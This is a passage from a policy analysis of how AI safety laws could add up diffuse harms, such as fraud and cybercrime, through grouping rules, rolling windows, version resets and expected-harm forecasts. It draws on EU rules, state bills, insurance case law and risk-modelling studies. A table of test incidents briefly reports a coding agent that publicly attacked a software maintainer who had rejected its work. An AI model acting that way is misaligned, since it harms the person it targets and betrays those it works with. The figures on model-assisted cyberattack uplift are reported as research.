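5. the share of causation, meaning how much of each loss the law attributes to the model

Each row below the first changes one of these choices and leaves the others alone.

| What the law counts | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All losses in a year from frauds the model assisted | 200,000 × $6,000 | $1.2 billion |
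| The same losses minus money recovered, if that is 20% | $1.2 billion × 0.8 | $960 million |
| Only losses from one criminal ring, which committed 3,000 of the frauds | 3,000 × $6,000 | $18 million |
| Losses in six months, if the frauds were evenly spread | 100,000 × $6,000 | $600 million |
| Losses from one version of the model, if three versions had equal shares | $1.2 billion ÷ 3 | $400 million |
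| 30% of the losses, as the model's share of causation | $1.2 billion × 0.3 | $360 million |

The frauds are the same in every row, but only the first method gives a total above $1 billion. The highest total is 67 times the lowest, while the two national estimates of AI-related fraud differ by a factor of seven. The wording of a statute could therefore matter more than the quality of the data.

### Deciding what to count

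Current US laws count casualties and property damage separately, so an incident can fall just short of both thresholds. Adding the two together would require assigning a dollar value to each life.

European financial regulation combines different kinds of harm without converting them into a single unit. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers computer failures at banks, insurers and other financial firms. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), issued by the European Commission, defines the "major" incidents these firms must report. A failure has to affect critical services and, in most cases, pass at least two of six thresholds. These include harm to more than 10% of clients or more than 100,000 clients, a duration of more than 24 hours, and costs above €100,000. An AI law could similarly avoid converting lives into dollars by setting lower thresholds of,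 say, 25 deaths or serious injuries and $500 million in damage, and applying when a set of events passes both. Events that together caused 40 deaths and $900 million in damage would then qualify.

A law that totals losses in dollars has to specify whether to subtract money that is later recovered. The DORA rules count a firm's losses before any recoveries. There is good reason to count fraud losses the same way, because a bank that refunds a customer only moves the loss from the customer to itself. Money that police seize from the criminals does reduce the total loss to everyone else, but it may arrive years later, and a total that keeps falling is a poor basis for a legal duty.

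DORA also partly answers the objection that nobody can measure diffuse harm. A firm that can't determine how many clients a failure affected must estimate the number using data from comparable periods. But unlike a bank, which knows who its clients are, an AI developer usually doesn't know who its users have defrauded.

### Grouping rules in AI bills

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have counted damage from separate cyberattacks together, but the governor vetoed it. The June 2024 draft covered $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure "via a single incident or multiple related incidents". By August the wording was "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks". Neither version set a time limit or defined "related" or "series". The June wording at least requires a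 connection between incidents, whereas a "series" could be any attacks that follow one another.

The phrase applied only to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. For crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight, SB 1047 required mass casualties or $500 million in damage and did not mention incidents. A court could have read that wording as covering one large theft or ten thousand small ones.

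California's next bill, SB 53, originally had broader wording than the resulting law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, described a threshold for harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A ring that commits 3,000 frauds is probably running one scheme, so its $18 million in losses would count together. The other 197,000 frauds would not, unless the same people were behind them. By September, only "a single incident" remained. The committee explained that legislators had narrowed the bill, including several definitions, to address opponents' concerns, but it did not discuss this phrase.

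The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (HB 3506), a separate bill from the enacted SB 315, has no single-incident test. It covers a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from any number of incidents. But it has no rule for grouping incidents and no set period for counting them, so the total could in principle run over a model's whole life.

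None of these bills, the three state laws or the FRONTIER Act adds up harm over a fixed period. The EU's AI Act does group some events in its definition of a "widespread infringement", which the European Commission (2025) quoted in draft guidelines on serious incidents. One form covers breaches by the same operator that have common features, such as the same unlawful practice, and occur at the same time in at least three member states. The breaches must also harm, or be likely to harm, the collective interests of individuals. This is a sensible way to group events, but it sets no total and applies only where someone has broken the law.

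### Grouping by root cause

The DORA rules group incidents more precisely. Separate failures at a financial firm count as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together pass the test for a major incident. Firms must check for such patterns every month, although very small firms are exempt. The Commission reasoned that repeated small failures can reveal serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk.

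Suppose a faulty update briefly shuts down a bank's payment service three times in one spring. Each outage affects a different 40,000 of the bank's two million clients and costs the bank €40,000. No single outage passes the threshold for clients or for costs. Together, the three outages affect 120,000 clients and cost €120,000, which passes both thresholds, so the bank has to report them.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) has a similar rule under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive. It applies to cloud providers, online marketplaces, search engines and social networks, among others. The six-month and root-cause conditions are the same, but only financial loss is totaled. The threshold is €500,000 or 5% of the company's yearly turnover, whichever is lower. Deaths don't need to be totaled because a single death already makes an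 incident significant.

An AI law could not copy either rule unchanged, because the financial losses they count are the company's own. If criminals used a model to steal $1.2 billion from the public, the developer might lose almost nothing.

Grouping by root cause works well when something has gone wrong inside the product. If a model tells sixty people the same wrong drug dose because of an error in its training data, that error is the root cause. Fraud is harder to group, because a model that writes a convincing message is doing what its developer built it to do. All 200,000 frauds belong together if the model's ability to write well counts as the root cause, but they might split into dozens of groups if the root cause has to be a particular safeguard that failed. The word "apparent" lets a company group events before it has finished investigating them, but it doesn't settle how broad a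 cause can be.

### How courts have read insurance clauses

Insurance policies have long had "aggregation clauses", which treat several claims as one. People have a financial reason to dispute the wording, so the case law shows how courts might treat a vague grouping rule.

The UK Supreme Court's *AIG Europe Limited v Woodman and others* (2017) concerned 214 people who had invested in planned holiday resorts in Turkey and Morocco. They claimed more than £10 million from solicitors, alleging that the solicitors had released their money to the developers without adequate security. The solicitors' insurer was liable for up to £3 million per claim, but claims counted as one if they arose from "similar acts or omissions in a series of related matters or transactions".

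The insurer argued that all the claims were one, which would have limited its liability to £3 million. The trial judge refused to group any of them, because no investor's transaction depended on another's. The Court of Appeal thought this too strict and required an "intrinsic" relationship between the transactions. The UK Supreme Court found that wording unsatisfactory and held that the transactions had to fit together in some way. On the facts before it, the court grouped investors in the same resort, because they were paying for a common project and shared a trust, but it kept the two resorts separate despite their "striking similarity". Two groups would make £6 million available, although the court left the parties free to argue the facts further.

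The three courts each applied a different test to the same phrase, so a legislature that writes "related incidents" into an AI law should define the term. Lord Toulson, who wrote the judgment, called the question "acutely fact sensitive". He also warned that if insurers could group all similar acts of negligence, the scope for grouping would be "almost limitless". An AI law that grouped every fraud involving a persuasive message would raise the same concern.

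Under the court's reasoning, sixty strangers who each received a wrong drug dose would probably not be in related transactions. But the policy also grouped claims that arose from "one act or omission". A developer's release of a model is arguably one act, and all the later harm arises from it. A drafter can therefore group harms broadly by tying them to the developer's act, or narrowly by requiring a connection between the victims or the offenders.

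### A test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried out a grouping rule on real AI incidents. They wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response:

1. **Causation:** AI was a causal factor.
2. **Scope:** no existing legal exclusion applies, such as one for military uses.
3. **Immediate escalation:** the incident involves help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, or loss of control. No harm has to have occurred yet.
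4. **Pattern detection:** the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones within a set period. If so, assessors treat them as a cluster.
5. **Harm:** the harm is of a recognised kind and reaches level 4 ("severe") or level 5 ("catastrophic").
6. **Spread:** containing the incident requires coordination between countries.
7. **Irreversibility:** permanent damage in one country has effects in others.
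8. **Near miss:** a narrowly avoided incident revealed a weakness that other systems or countries share.

An incident escalates if it meets the third criterion, or if it is severe and spreads across borders. Less serious incidents that still point to a wider risk lead to an alert, and assessors discard the rest. The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents, using the evidence available at different times. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

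| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored espionage using Anthropic's Claude Code; Grok's sexualised images; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian-funded influence campaign; pro-Russian websites that planted disinformation for AI models to learn from |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
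| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot, where AI involvement was unconfirmed; military targeting, which was out of scope; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a future school shooter, where AI was not a cause |

Pattern detection contributed to four of the five escalations, all except the espionage case. Pattern detection made the clearest difference for Grok's images and for psychological harm. A single image or conversation fell below the severity threshold, but grouping let the researchers assess the total.

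Gomez and colleagues reported that these two passed the severity criterion once they were grouped, although neither reached level 4 for any one kind of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored level 3 for several kinds at once, and the criteria have no method for adding those scores. The decision to escalate therefore seems to have rested on the researchers' judgement that the overall harm was severe, and other assessors might have disagreed.

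Gomez and colleagues acknowledged that ten incidents can't represent every AI risk and that the exercise involved judgement calls. They also wrote the criteria they were testing. Most of the incidents were already well known for being serious, so the exercise can show that grouping catches harm that a single-incident test misses, but not how often grouping trivial complaints would cause a false alarm. A legislature would want to know that before adopting such a rule.

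The exercise also showed that the company with the data may not see the pattern. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian campaigns, and the researchers concluded that even complete data from every developer would not have revealed them. A law would need to have a public body collect and group reports from different sources. For psychological harm, Gomez and colleagues doubted that any incident-based rule would work, because the harm is continuous and would always meet the criteria for spread.

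### Choosing the period

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (U.S. Code, *Title 18 § 1030*), the main US law against hacking, already totals small losses over a year. Someone who breaks into a computer and recklessly damages it generally faces up to one year in prison for a first offence. The maximum rises to five years if, "during any 1-year period", the offence causes at least $5,000 in losses to one or more people or damages ten or more computers. A hacker who costs fifty people $100 each within a year would reach the $5,000 threshold.

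Under this law, only federal prosecutors may add losses from "a related course of conduct" that affected other computers. Private plaintiffs also cannot sue on the basis of the ten-computer count alone. An AI law could similarly set a broad total that only a regulator can use, which might ease developers' fears that every total would become the basis for a lawsuit.

"Any 1-year period" is a rolling window, which can start on any date. With a fixed calendar year, a model that contributed to $600 million in fraud in November and December and another $600 million in January and February would stay below $1 billion in both years. A rolling window would count the full $1.2 billion. A rolling window takes more work because someone has to keep recalculating the total, but this seems manageable given the monthly checks under DORA.

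A six-month window may suit computer failures, which companies notice quickly. Fraud and psychological harm can take much longer to develop and come to light, so 12 months seems a more reasonable minimum. With a window of many years, almost any popular model would reach the threshold.

The law also needs a rule for dating each harm. If someone talks to a chatbot for five months and then dies, the date of death is much easier to establish than the date of the conversation that mattered most. Victims of fraud may not discover their losses until the window has closed, so a regulator should be able to add late reports to an earlier total. The hacking law similarly gives private plaintiffs two years to sue from either the act or the discovery of the damage.

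Inflation gradually lowers the real value of any fixed dollar threshold. SB 1047 would have adjusted its $500 million figure every year. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act has used the same $5 million minimum for an attack since Congress passed it in 2002. That minimum would be nearly $9 million in 2025 prices (Webel, 2025, *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*).

### Two meanings of "aggregate cap"

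An "aggregate cap" of $1 billion could mean that a developer's duties begin when harm reaches $1 billion, or that nobody has to pay compensation beyond $1 billion. These meanings have opposite effects on victims, so a drafter should avoid the term and state which one they intend.

The terrorism insurance law has both kinds of limit. Congress created the programme after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when insurers largely stopped covering terrorism, and it reimburses them for part of their losses. Webel set out how it works:

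- The Treasury must first certify an attack that caused more than $5 million in losses.
- Losses from terrorism must exceed $200 million for the year before the government pays anything. This is the trigger.
- Each insurer then bears losses equal to 20% of its premiums for the relevant types of insurance, and the government pays 80% of the rest.
- Once total losses for the year pass $100 billion, neither the government nor the insurers owe anything more. This is the ceiling.

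Grouping more events together makes a trigger easier to reach, which helps the people the law protects. When the law sets a ceiling, grouping can hurt them because more victims have to share the same limited sum, which is why the insurer in the *Woodman* case wanted one large group. Anyone who borrows a grouping clause from an insurance policy should check whether it was used there for a trigger or a ceiling.

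The terrorism programme has serious limits as a precedent for diffuse harm. The Treasury has never certified an attack, so nobody has had to calculate a yearly total under it. Its $5 million minimum also restricts the total to large events. The same minimum in an AI law would exclude every one of the 200,000 frauds from the total.

A total also depends on which events the law counts. In *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act*, a statement for the Government Accountability Office, Naamane (2025) explained that even a catastrophic cyberattack might not qualify as terrorism, because it might not be violent or dangerous, might be purely for profit, or might do its damage on a server abroad. The narrow lists of conduct in the present AI laws would similarly exclude some harmful events from any total.

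### When a new version resets the count

If the law counts harm separately for each model, a developer could stay below the threshold by releasing new versions. Three versions that each contribute to $400 million in fraud would all fall below it. This could happen unintentionally, since companies often replace their models for ordinary commercial reasons.

SB 1047 dealt with part of the problem by also covering a model's "derivatives". These included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies, meaning copies trained on additional data. Fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million counted as creating a new model. The June draft had set the threshold at 25% of the computing power used to train the original.

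Apparently by mistake, the final wording covered fine-tuned derivatives below the computing limit only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it excluded the cheap modifications that people make most often, although a court might have found another way to include them.

Computing power is also the wrong measure for deciding when the count goes back to zero. A developer could use a great deal of it to retrain a model without fixing the weakness that swindlers exploit, or fix the weakness with an update that uses very little. SB 53 uses a vaguer phrase, requiring a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a model, and each large developer describes in its own published plan how it decides what is substantial. This may be acceptable for deciding when to publish a report, but it would be a bad way to decide when to reset the count, because the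 developer would control when that happens.

The simplest way to group events is by developer. SB 53's $500 million revenue test already adds up the revenue of a company and its affiliates over the preceding calendar year. Adding up harm in the same way would prevent a company from avoiding the threshold by renaming a model or moving it to a subsidiary. It would also count unrelated problems in different products together, but requiring the events to share a root cause would mostly prevent that.

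Developers could fairly argue that they should get credit for fixing a problem. A rolling window gives them some, since losses drop out of the total after 12 months. The law could go further and restart the count when a developer proves that a new version has removed the root cause. The burden of proof should be on the developer because it has the test results.

### How much of each loss to count

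Crediting a model with 30% of the $1.2 billion could mean that 60,000 of the 200,000 frauds would not have happened without it, or that it did 30% of the work in every fraud. The total is $360 million either way, but the evidence is different. The first claim requires a baseline estimate of how many frauds would have happened without the model, while the second requires an arbitrary division of responsibility among the criminals, the model and any other tools they used.

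The present laws avoid both problems by counting a loss in full if the model materially contributed. HB 3506 has a somewhat clearer version of this test for harm that another person inflicts, which counts only if the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely". A model that corrected a scammer's spelling would probably not meet this standard, but one that held a thousand conversations at once probably would.

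This kind of test is more practical than a percentage because auditors can apply it to one fraud at a time and estimate the total from a sample. Suppose they examine a random 1,000 of the 200,000 frauds and find that the model made 300 of them substantially easier. If those frauds were of average size, the losses that count would be about $360 million, with a margin of error of roughly $34 million. The losses that count would exceed $1 billion only if more than five in six frauds met the test.

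A law may have to divide losses between developers if it orders them to pay compensation, but not if it only requires an investigation or a report.

### Does a fixed total penalise popular models?

A model with more users reaches a fixed total more easily. Suppose the model in the example has 400 million users, so that there is one fraud for every 2,000 users. A smaller competitor's model has 4 million users and contributes to 20,000 frauds, or one for every 200 users. The losses from those frauds come to only $120 million, so a $1 billion threshold would not cover the competitor's model, even though it is ten times as dangerous per user as the larger one, which would be covered.

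This is a flaw if the purpose is to identify badly designed products. It matters less if the purpose is to find where the public is losing the most money, because $1.2 billion in losses is a large problem however many users the model has. The present laws already accept some of this unfairness, since they set the same threshold of 50 people for every model and impose heavier duties only on companies with high revenue.

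If the law used a rate per user instead of a total, a developer could lower its rate by signing up millions of people who have no interest in fraud, even as the number of victims kept growing.

The EU rules combine percentages with fixed numbers. DORA's client threshold is either 10% of a firm's clients or 100,000 clients. The European Commission explained that it included the fixed number mainly for larger firms, where a failure can hurt many people but still fall below 10% of clients. Under the NIS2 rules, several of the thresholds for online services are 5% of EU users or 1 million users, whichever is smaller. For a service with 4 million users, that is 200,000 people, or 5%. For one with 400 million users, it is 1 million people, or 0.25%. The Commission therefore accepted a stricter percentage for popular services.

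An AI law could similarly set a fixed total for large models and a rate for smaller ones, with a minimum total so that a handful of frauds at a tiny company would not count. The clause below does this. Its round numbers are only illustrative.

> *The following illustrative clause is not in any bill.* (a) Losses from fraud to which a developer's frontier models materially contributed count together if they occurred within any 12 months and have the same apparent root cause in the models or their safeguards. (b) Paragraph (a) applies across all versions of a model and all affiliates of the developer. Losses from a later version do not count if the developer shows that it removed the root cause. (c) Each loss counts once and in full, with no deduction for amounts recovered. (d) The developer shall notify the agency when the total exceeds $1 billion, or when it exceeds both $100 million and $10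 per user. (e) This section does not limit the compensation that any person may recover.

The smaller competitor would have to notify the agency if its frauds had a common root cause, because its $120 million in losses comes to $30 per user. The larger model's losses are only $3 per user, so its developer would have to report only if a common root cause accounted for more than $1 billion of the $1.2 billion. A regulator might argue that the cause was the model's willingness to write persuasive messages to strangers, which could cover nearly all the frauds. The developer might argue that criminals had bypassed a dozen separate safeguards in different ways. The legislature could prevent much of this dispute by listing the root causes that count or authorizing the agency to define them before any losses occur.

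## How would an expected-harm test work?

A yearly total can pass a threshold only after people have been hurt. A law could instead ask how much harm a model is likely to add over the coming year, and apply when that estimate is too high. To make the estimate, researchers divide the harm into routes, such as phishing or ransomware, and multiply three numbers for each one:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

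They do this once for a world with the model and once for a world without it, which is the baseline. The difference is the harm that the model adds on that route, and the total is the sum over all routes:

added harm = sum of (harm with the model − harm without it)

Here is the calculation for two routes, with invented figures:

| Route | Without the model | With the model | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
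| Scam messages | 10 million × 1% × $6,000 = $600 million | 15 million × 1.2% × $6,000 = $1.08 billion | $480 million |
| Ransomware against small firms | 20,000 × 5% × $500,000 = $500 million | 26,000 × 8% × $500,000 = $1.04 billion | $540 million |
| Total | $1.1 billion | $2.12 billion | $1.02 billion |

In this example, criminals try more often and succeed more often. Neither increase adds $1 billion alone, but together they do. A model could also raise the harm per success, for instance by helping a gang pick richer victims.

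### A forecast instead of a count

Counting past harm requires records of who was hurt and how, but a developer can forecast harm before release, while it can still change the model or restrict who uses it. A forecast can also cover a standing condition, such as the 60 extra deaths a year in the earlier example, which nobody can identify individually.

The drawback is that events rarely show whether a forecast was right. If a developer predicts $1.02 billion in added losses and the losses seem to be $700 million, the forecast may have been too high, or losses may have been low that year by chance.

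The "foreseeable and material risk" standard in the state laws also concerns future harm, but it specifies no probability and covers only what one incident could do. An expected-harm test uses an explicit number, and small harms count toward it. It is weaker for unlikely disasters, because multiplying even a very large harm by a very low probability can give a small result.

### Where the method comes from

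*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed limits on the likelihood and severity of harm from AI, modelled on those in other industries. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies mostly set capability thresholds instead, which describe what a model can do. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a capability and how good society's defences are.

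There is a precedent for adding up routes too. US space regulators used to set separate limits for the dangers of debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. The regulators replaced these with one limit for all three combined, set at roughly the sum of the old ones, as Koessler and colleagues described.

Koessler and colleagues recommended using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and otherwise as only one consideration among several, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. They thought the case for risk thresholds was especially strong where a single event causes large-scale harm. Their paper therefore supports calculating expected harm more than it supports applying that calculation to diffuse harm.

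The arithmetic became a working procedure when Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider risk.
2. Break each one into attackers, attempts per attacker, stages of the attack and damage.
3. Estimate the baseline without AI.
4. Choose indicators of what a model can do, usually benchmark scores.
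5. Ask experts how a model with a given score would change each number.
6. Combine the answers into a range of possible totals.

The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), gives a simple example. If 10 ransomware gangs each attempt 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $800,000 in damage, the expected damage is about $102 million a year. As a check, the researchers calculated that these inputs implied ransoms of about $2.1 million per gang, or $210,000 for each of ten members before costs, which seemed plausible for ransomware criminals.

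For the fifth step, experts take benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and estimate, for each one, how often an attack would succeed if that were the hardest task the model could do. They give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range, then discuss their answers and revise them. A computer draws values from the ranges many times, which produces a spread of totals instead of a single figure.

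This works best for crimes with an attacker, a sequence of steps and a measurable loss. Murray and colleagues have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. They believe it would also suit harmful manipulation, but make no such claim about bias or gradual harms such as disruption of the labour market. Mental-health harm is hard to estimate this way because nobody knows how often a user in crisis gets a bad answer or how often that leads to a death.

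Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) already sets thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation at the point where a model would cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The framework gives no figure for "severe", and the company acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. A commentary on the update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. A legislature that borrowed the phrase would have to add a figure for "severe" and an outside check on developers' assessments.

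### An estimate for cybercrime

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues used the formula to put the companies' cyber thresholds on a common scale. They divided the estimated yearly cost of cybercrime, $500 billion (range $100 billion to $1 trillion), among ten routes. Then they asked what would happen if the public had access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

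Their largest route is phishing for passwords. They assumed 80 million attempts a year without AI, and that AI would add another 20%, or 16 million. If 12% of those succeed and each costs $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion. The ten routes fall into three groups:

| Type of attack | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| Low-skill and high-volume: phishing, common malware, business email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $49.65 billion |
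| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $18 billion |
| The most sophisticated attacks, including on national infrastructure | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $67.9 billion |

About 73% of the harm comes from the first group, in which most individual losses are far too small to meet a single-incident test. The researchers chose the numbers for each route so that the baseline would add up to $500 billion, which makes the large share from small crimes a modelling choice rather than a finding. They warned against treating that share as strong support for an aggregate law.

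They also warned that the inputs for each route are their own "priors", meaning judgements they made before collecting proper evidence. They compared their yearly total with the $1 billion figure in the state laws only as a rough reference, because that figure applies to a single incident. They added that the $500 billion includes spending on cybersecurity, which the laws would not count as property damage.

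The best evidence in the estimate concerns attacks on large companies. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, so Anterola and colleagues used a success rate of 60%. They also multiplied estimates for each stage of such an attack, mostly taken from a ransomware scenario, and got 8.4%, about a seventh as much. They did not resolve the discrepancy. With the lower rate, the total would be about $52 billion.

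The total could also be too low, because the calculation counts only the extra attacks and leaves out any improvement in existing criminals' success. If AI raised the success rate of all phishing from 10% to 12%, phishing alone would add $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion.

Anterola and colleagues calculated the dollar figure but chose not to use it in the trigger they proposed for cyber risk. A model would cross their lowest threshold once it could complete the simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, under fixed test conditions. They wrote that this threshold would stand even if someone revised the harm estimates. A legislature considering a trigger based on expected harm should take their choice into account.

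### How much access would have to shrink

The same model can do very different amounts of harm depending on who can use it. Anterola and colleagues multiplied the harm on each route by a factor for each kind of release, and repeated the calculation for the low, central and high estimates of cybercrime:

| Who can use the model | If cybercrime costs $100 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
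| Anyone can download it | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone can use it online | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

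To keep the added harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut criminals' effective use of the model to about 1.5% of what public access allows ($1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion). The limit would be about 7% with the low estimate of cybercrime and about 0.7% with the high estimate. Anterola and colleagues offered the 1.5% as a target for auditors to test, not as evidence that any company's vetting achieves it.

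The row for vetted customers depends heavily on a guess that vetting would cut the harm from low-skill attacks to between 0.1% and 0.5% of its level under public access. If the true figure were 2%, the total would be about $1.2 billion and the model would fail the test. Auditors could measure much of vetting's effect directly, for example by trying to open accounts with false identities and counting how many get through.

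### Gross harm or net harm?

The $67.9 billion is gross harm, because Anterola and colleagues left out what defenders do with the same model. Companies can use it to find weaknesses in their own software, filter phishing emails and respond to break-ins. Net harm is gross harm minus the harm these uses prevent.

To see how much this could matter, the researchers reduced the harm from low-skill attacks, where they judged defensive AI to be most mature:

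| Share of low-skill harm that defenders prevent | Total added harm |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| All of it | $18.25 billion |

Even the last figure is far above $1 billion, but the offsets are hypothetical. The table also does not go below zero for low-skill attacks, although defensive use could in principle prevent more crime than the model adds.

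A law should probably let developers subtract prevented harm of the same kind, since a model that reduces cybercrime overall is not a cybercrime problem. Developers should have to meet the same standard of proof for the reduction that applies to the harm. Who gets the protection also matters, because if banks block more fraud while small charities lose more to it, net harm could fall even as the people least able to defend themselves become worse off.

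### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline may matter even more. Google DeepMind's thresholds define added harm relative to a world without generative AI. But when the company decides whether a release is acceptable, it also considers what other public models can do. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if a rival's model is similarly capable and has few safeguards.

Both comparisons are reasonable, but they give very different answers. Anterola and colleagues calculated that a public model with no ability to complete the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion in harm a year, if their other assumptions stayed the same. On that basis, almost any popular chatbot would exceed a $1 billion threshold. Ten such models would together add $499 billion, as much as the harm from all existing cybercrime, because the calculation attributes to each model crimes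 that any of the others could have assisted.

If the baseline is instead a world that already has such models, Mythos Preview would add $18 billion in expected harm, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed the simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, would add $6 billion. This baseline separates the more dangerous model from the less dangerous one, but it excludes the $49.65 billion from low-skill attacks, which is the diffuse harm that an aggregate law was supposed to cover.

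Koessler and colleagues saw a further danger in counting the models that competitors are expected to release. Each company could then behave recklessly partly because it assumed the others would. They concluded that whoever sets a threshold must define the baseline clearly. For diffuse harm, the world without generative AI seems the better baseline, with the second comparison reported beside it.

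### Why there is no figure for biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and stopped before producing a number. For cybercrime, researchers can use breach reports and victim surveys to correct a bad estimate. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed a success rate, and any casualty figure is hypothetical. Experts can still give estimates, but there is no record of past attacks to check them against.

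They also found no test that covers the whole path to an attack, has been validated by outsiders, and isn't already nearly mastered by current models. A 2024 experiment by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams made with and without a chatbot, but it scored whole plans, not separate stages. In Anthropic's trials, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written protocols as people without it, and the figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97. The company then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results had no published margins of error, so the differences between models could be noise.

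The structure of the calculation is uncertain too. If an attacker has to get through every stage, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose the planning stage succeeds half the time and the laboratory work once in 1,000 attempts. Perfect planning advice would only raise the overall chance from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. But an attacker may have several ways around a difficult stage, and AI may make laboratory work easier, so the laboratory stage may limit attackers less than this calculation suggests. Anterola and colleagues left these questions to a future panel of experts.

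### Rare disasters nearly vanish

Suppose a model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster that does $100 billion in damage. Its expected harm is $100 billion ÷ 1,000, or $100 million a year. Another model is certain to cause $1 billion in small losses a year. An expected-harm test would rank the second model as ten times worse, and a $1 billion threshold would not cover the first.

The cybercrime estimate has a real example of this. Its most severe route is an attack that compromises systems on a national scale and costs $10 billion. Anterola and colleagues assumed 12 attempts a year, 2% more attempts because of AI, and a 1-in-1,000 chance that an extra attempt succeeds. The expected added harm is 12 × 0.02 × 0.001 × $10 billion, or $2.4 million. That is about one part in 28,000 of their total, so a developer could ignore this route without visibly changing the total.

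Some people would accept that result because they give a dollar lost in a disaster the same weight as any other dollar lost. But disasters can be irreversible, and the estimates are likely to be too low. Murray and colleagues warned that their method probably underestimates total risk when a few extreme events account for much of the harm, and recommended modelling those events separately.

Koessler and colleagues describe a Dutch nuclear safety limit that tightens faster than the number of deaths rises. It allows a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100 and 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000. With the same limit for 10 deaths, a rule based only on expected deaths would allow 1 in a million for 100 deaths and 1 in 10 million for 1,000.

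The opposite problem is that a speculative disaster can outweigh every other harm in the total. If someone assigns a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance to $100 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $10 billion a year, and the outcome depends on the least reliable number in the assessment. Leaving extreme events out of the sum avoids both problems, but those events then need a separate rule. The single-incident test already covers much of this, although it gives no probability. An expected-harm test should therefore supplement the single-incident test rather than replace it.

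### Invented precision

An obvious objection is that the test multiplies several guesses to produce a number that looks like a measurement. In the two-route example at the start, lowering ransomware's success rate from 8% to 7% cuts the total from $1.02 billion to $890 million, so a difference of one percentage point determines whether the law applies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found little research on how to express frontier AI risk as a measure, and warned against adopting simplified scores too early.

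The usual reply is to require a range. Murray and colleagues built ranges into their method, but Anterola and colleagues postponed that step, so their $67.9 billion figure is a single calculation rather than the midpoint of a simulated range. They did show that the estimated harm from public access stays above $1 billion across the whole range of baseline cybercrime estimates, but this addresses uncertainty only in the baseline. The assumed increase in attacks is not based on any measurement. If AI added 0.2% more phishing instead of 20%, and the increases from other routes were cut in proportion, the total would be $679 million.

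Ranges help only if they account for the uncertain inputs. Such a range might run from a few hundred million dollars to over $100 billion. It would still show whether expected harm is above or below any threshold outside it. When the threshold lies inside the range, the law at least makes clear that nobody knows whether expected harm exceeds it.

The indicators also become less useful as models improve. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) linked scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, to probabilities in a risk model. About a year later, Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench because models were solving about 93% of it. A statute that named a benchmark would soon be out of date, so an agency should choose the indicators and revise them.

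### Gaming the inputs

A developer that wants to release a model has a strong incentive to choose low numbers. Koessler and colleagues worried that companies could exploit the uncertainty to get the answer they wanted and make it look rigorous. Their suggested remedies include checks by regulators, outside assessors, and splitting an attack into stages so that each assessor estimates only one, which makes it harder for any assessor to steer the total.

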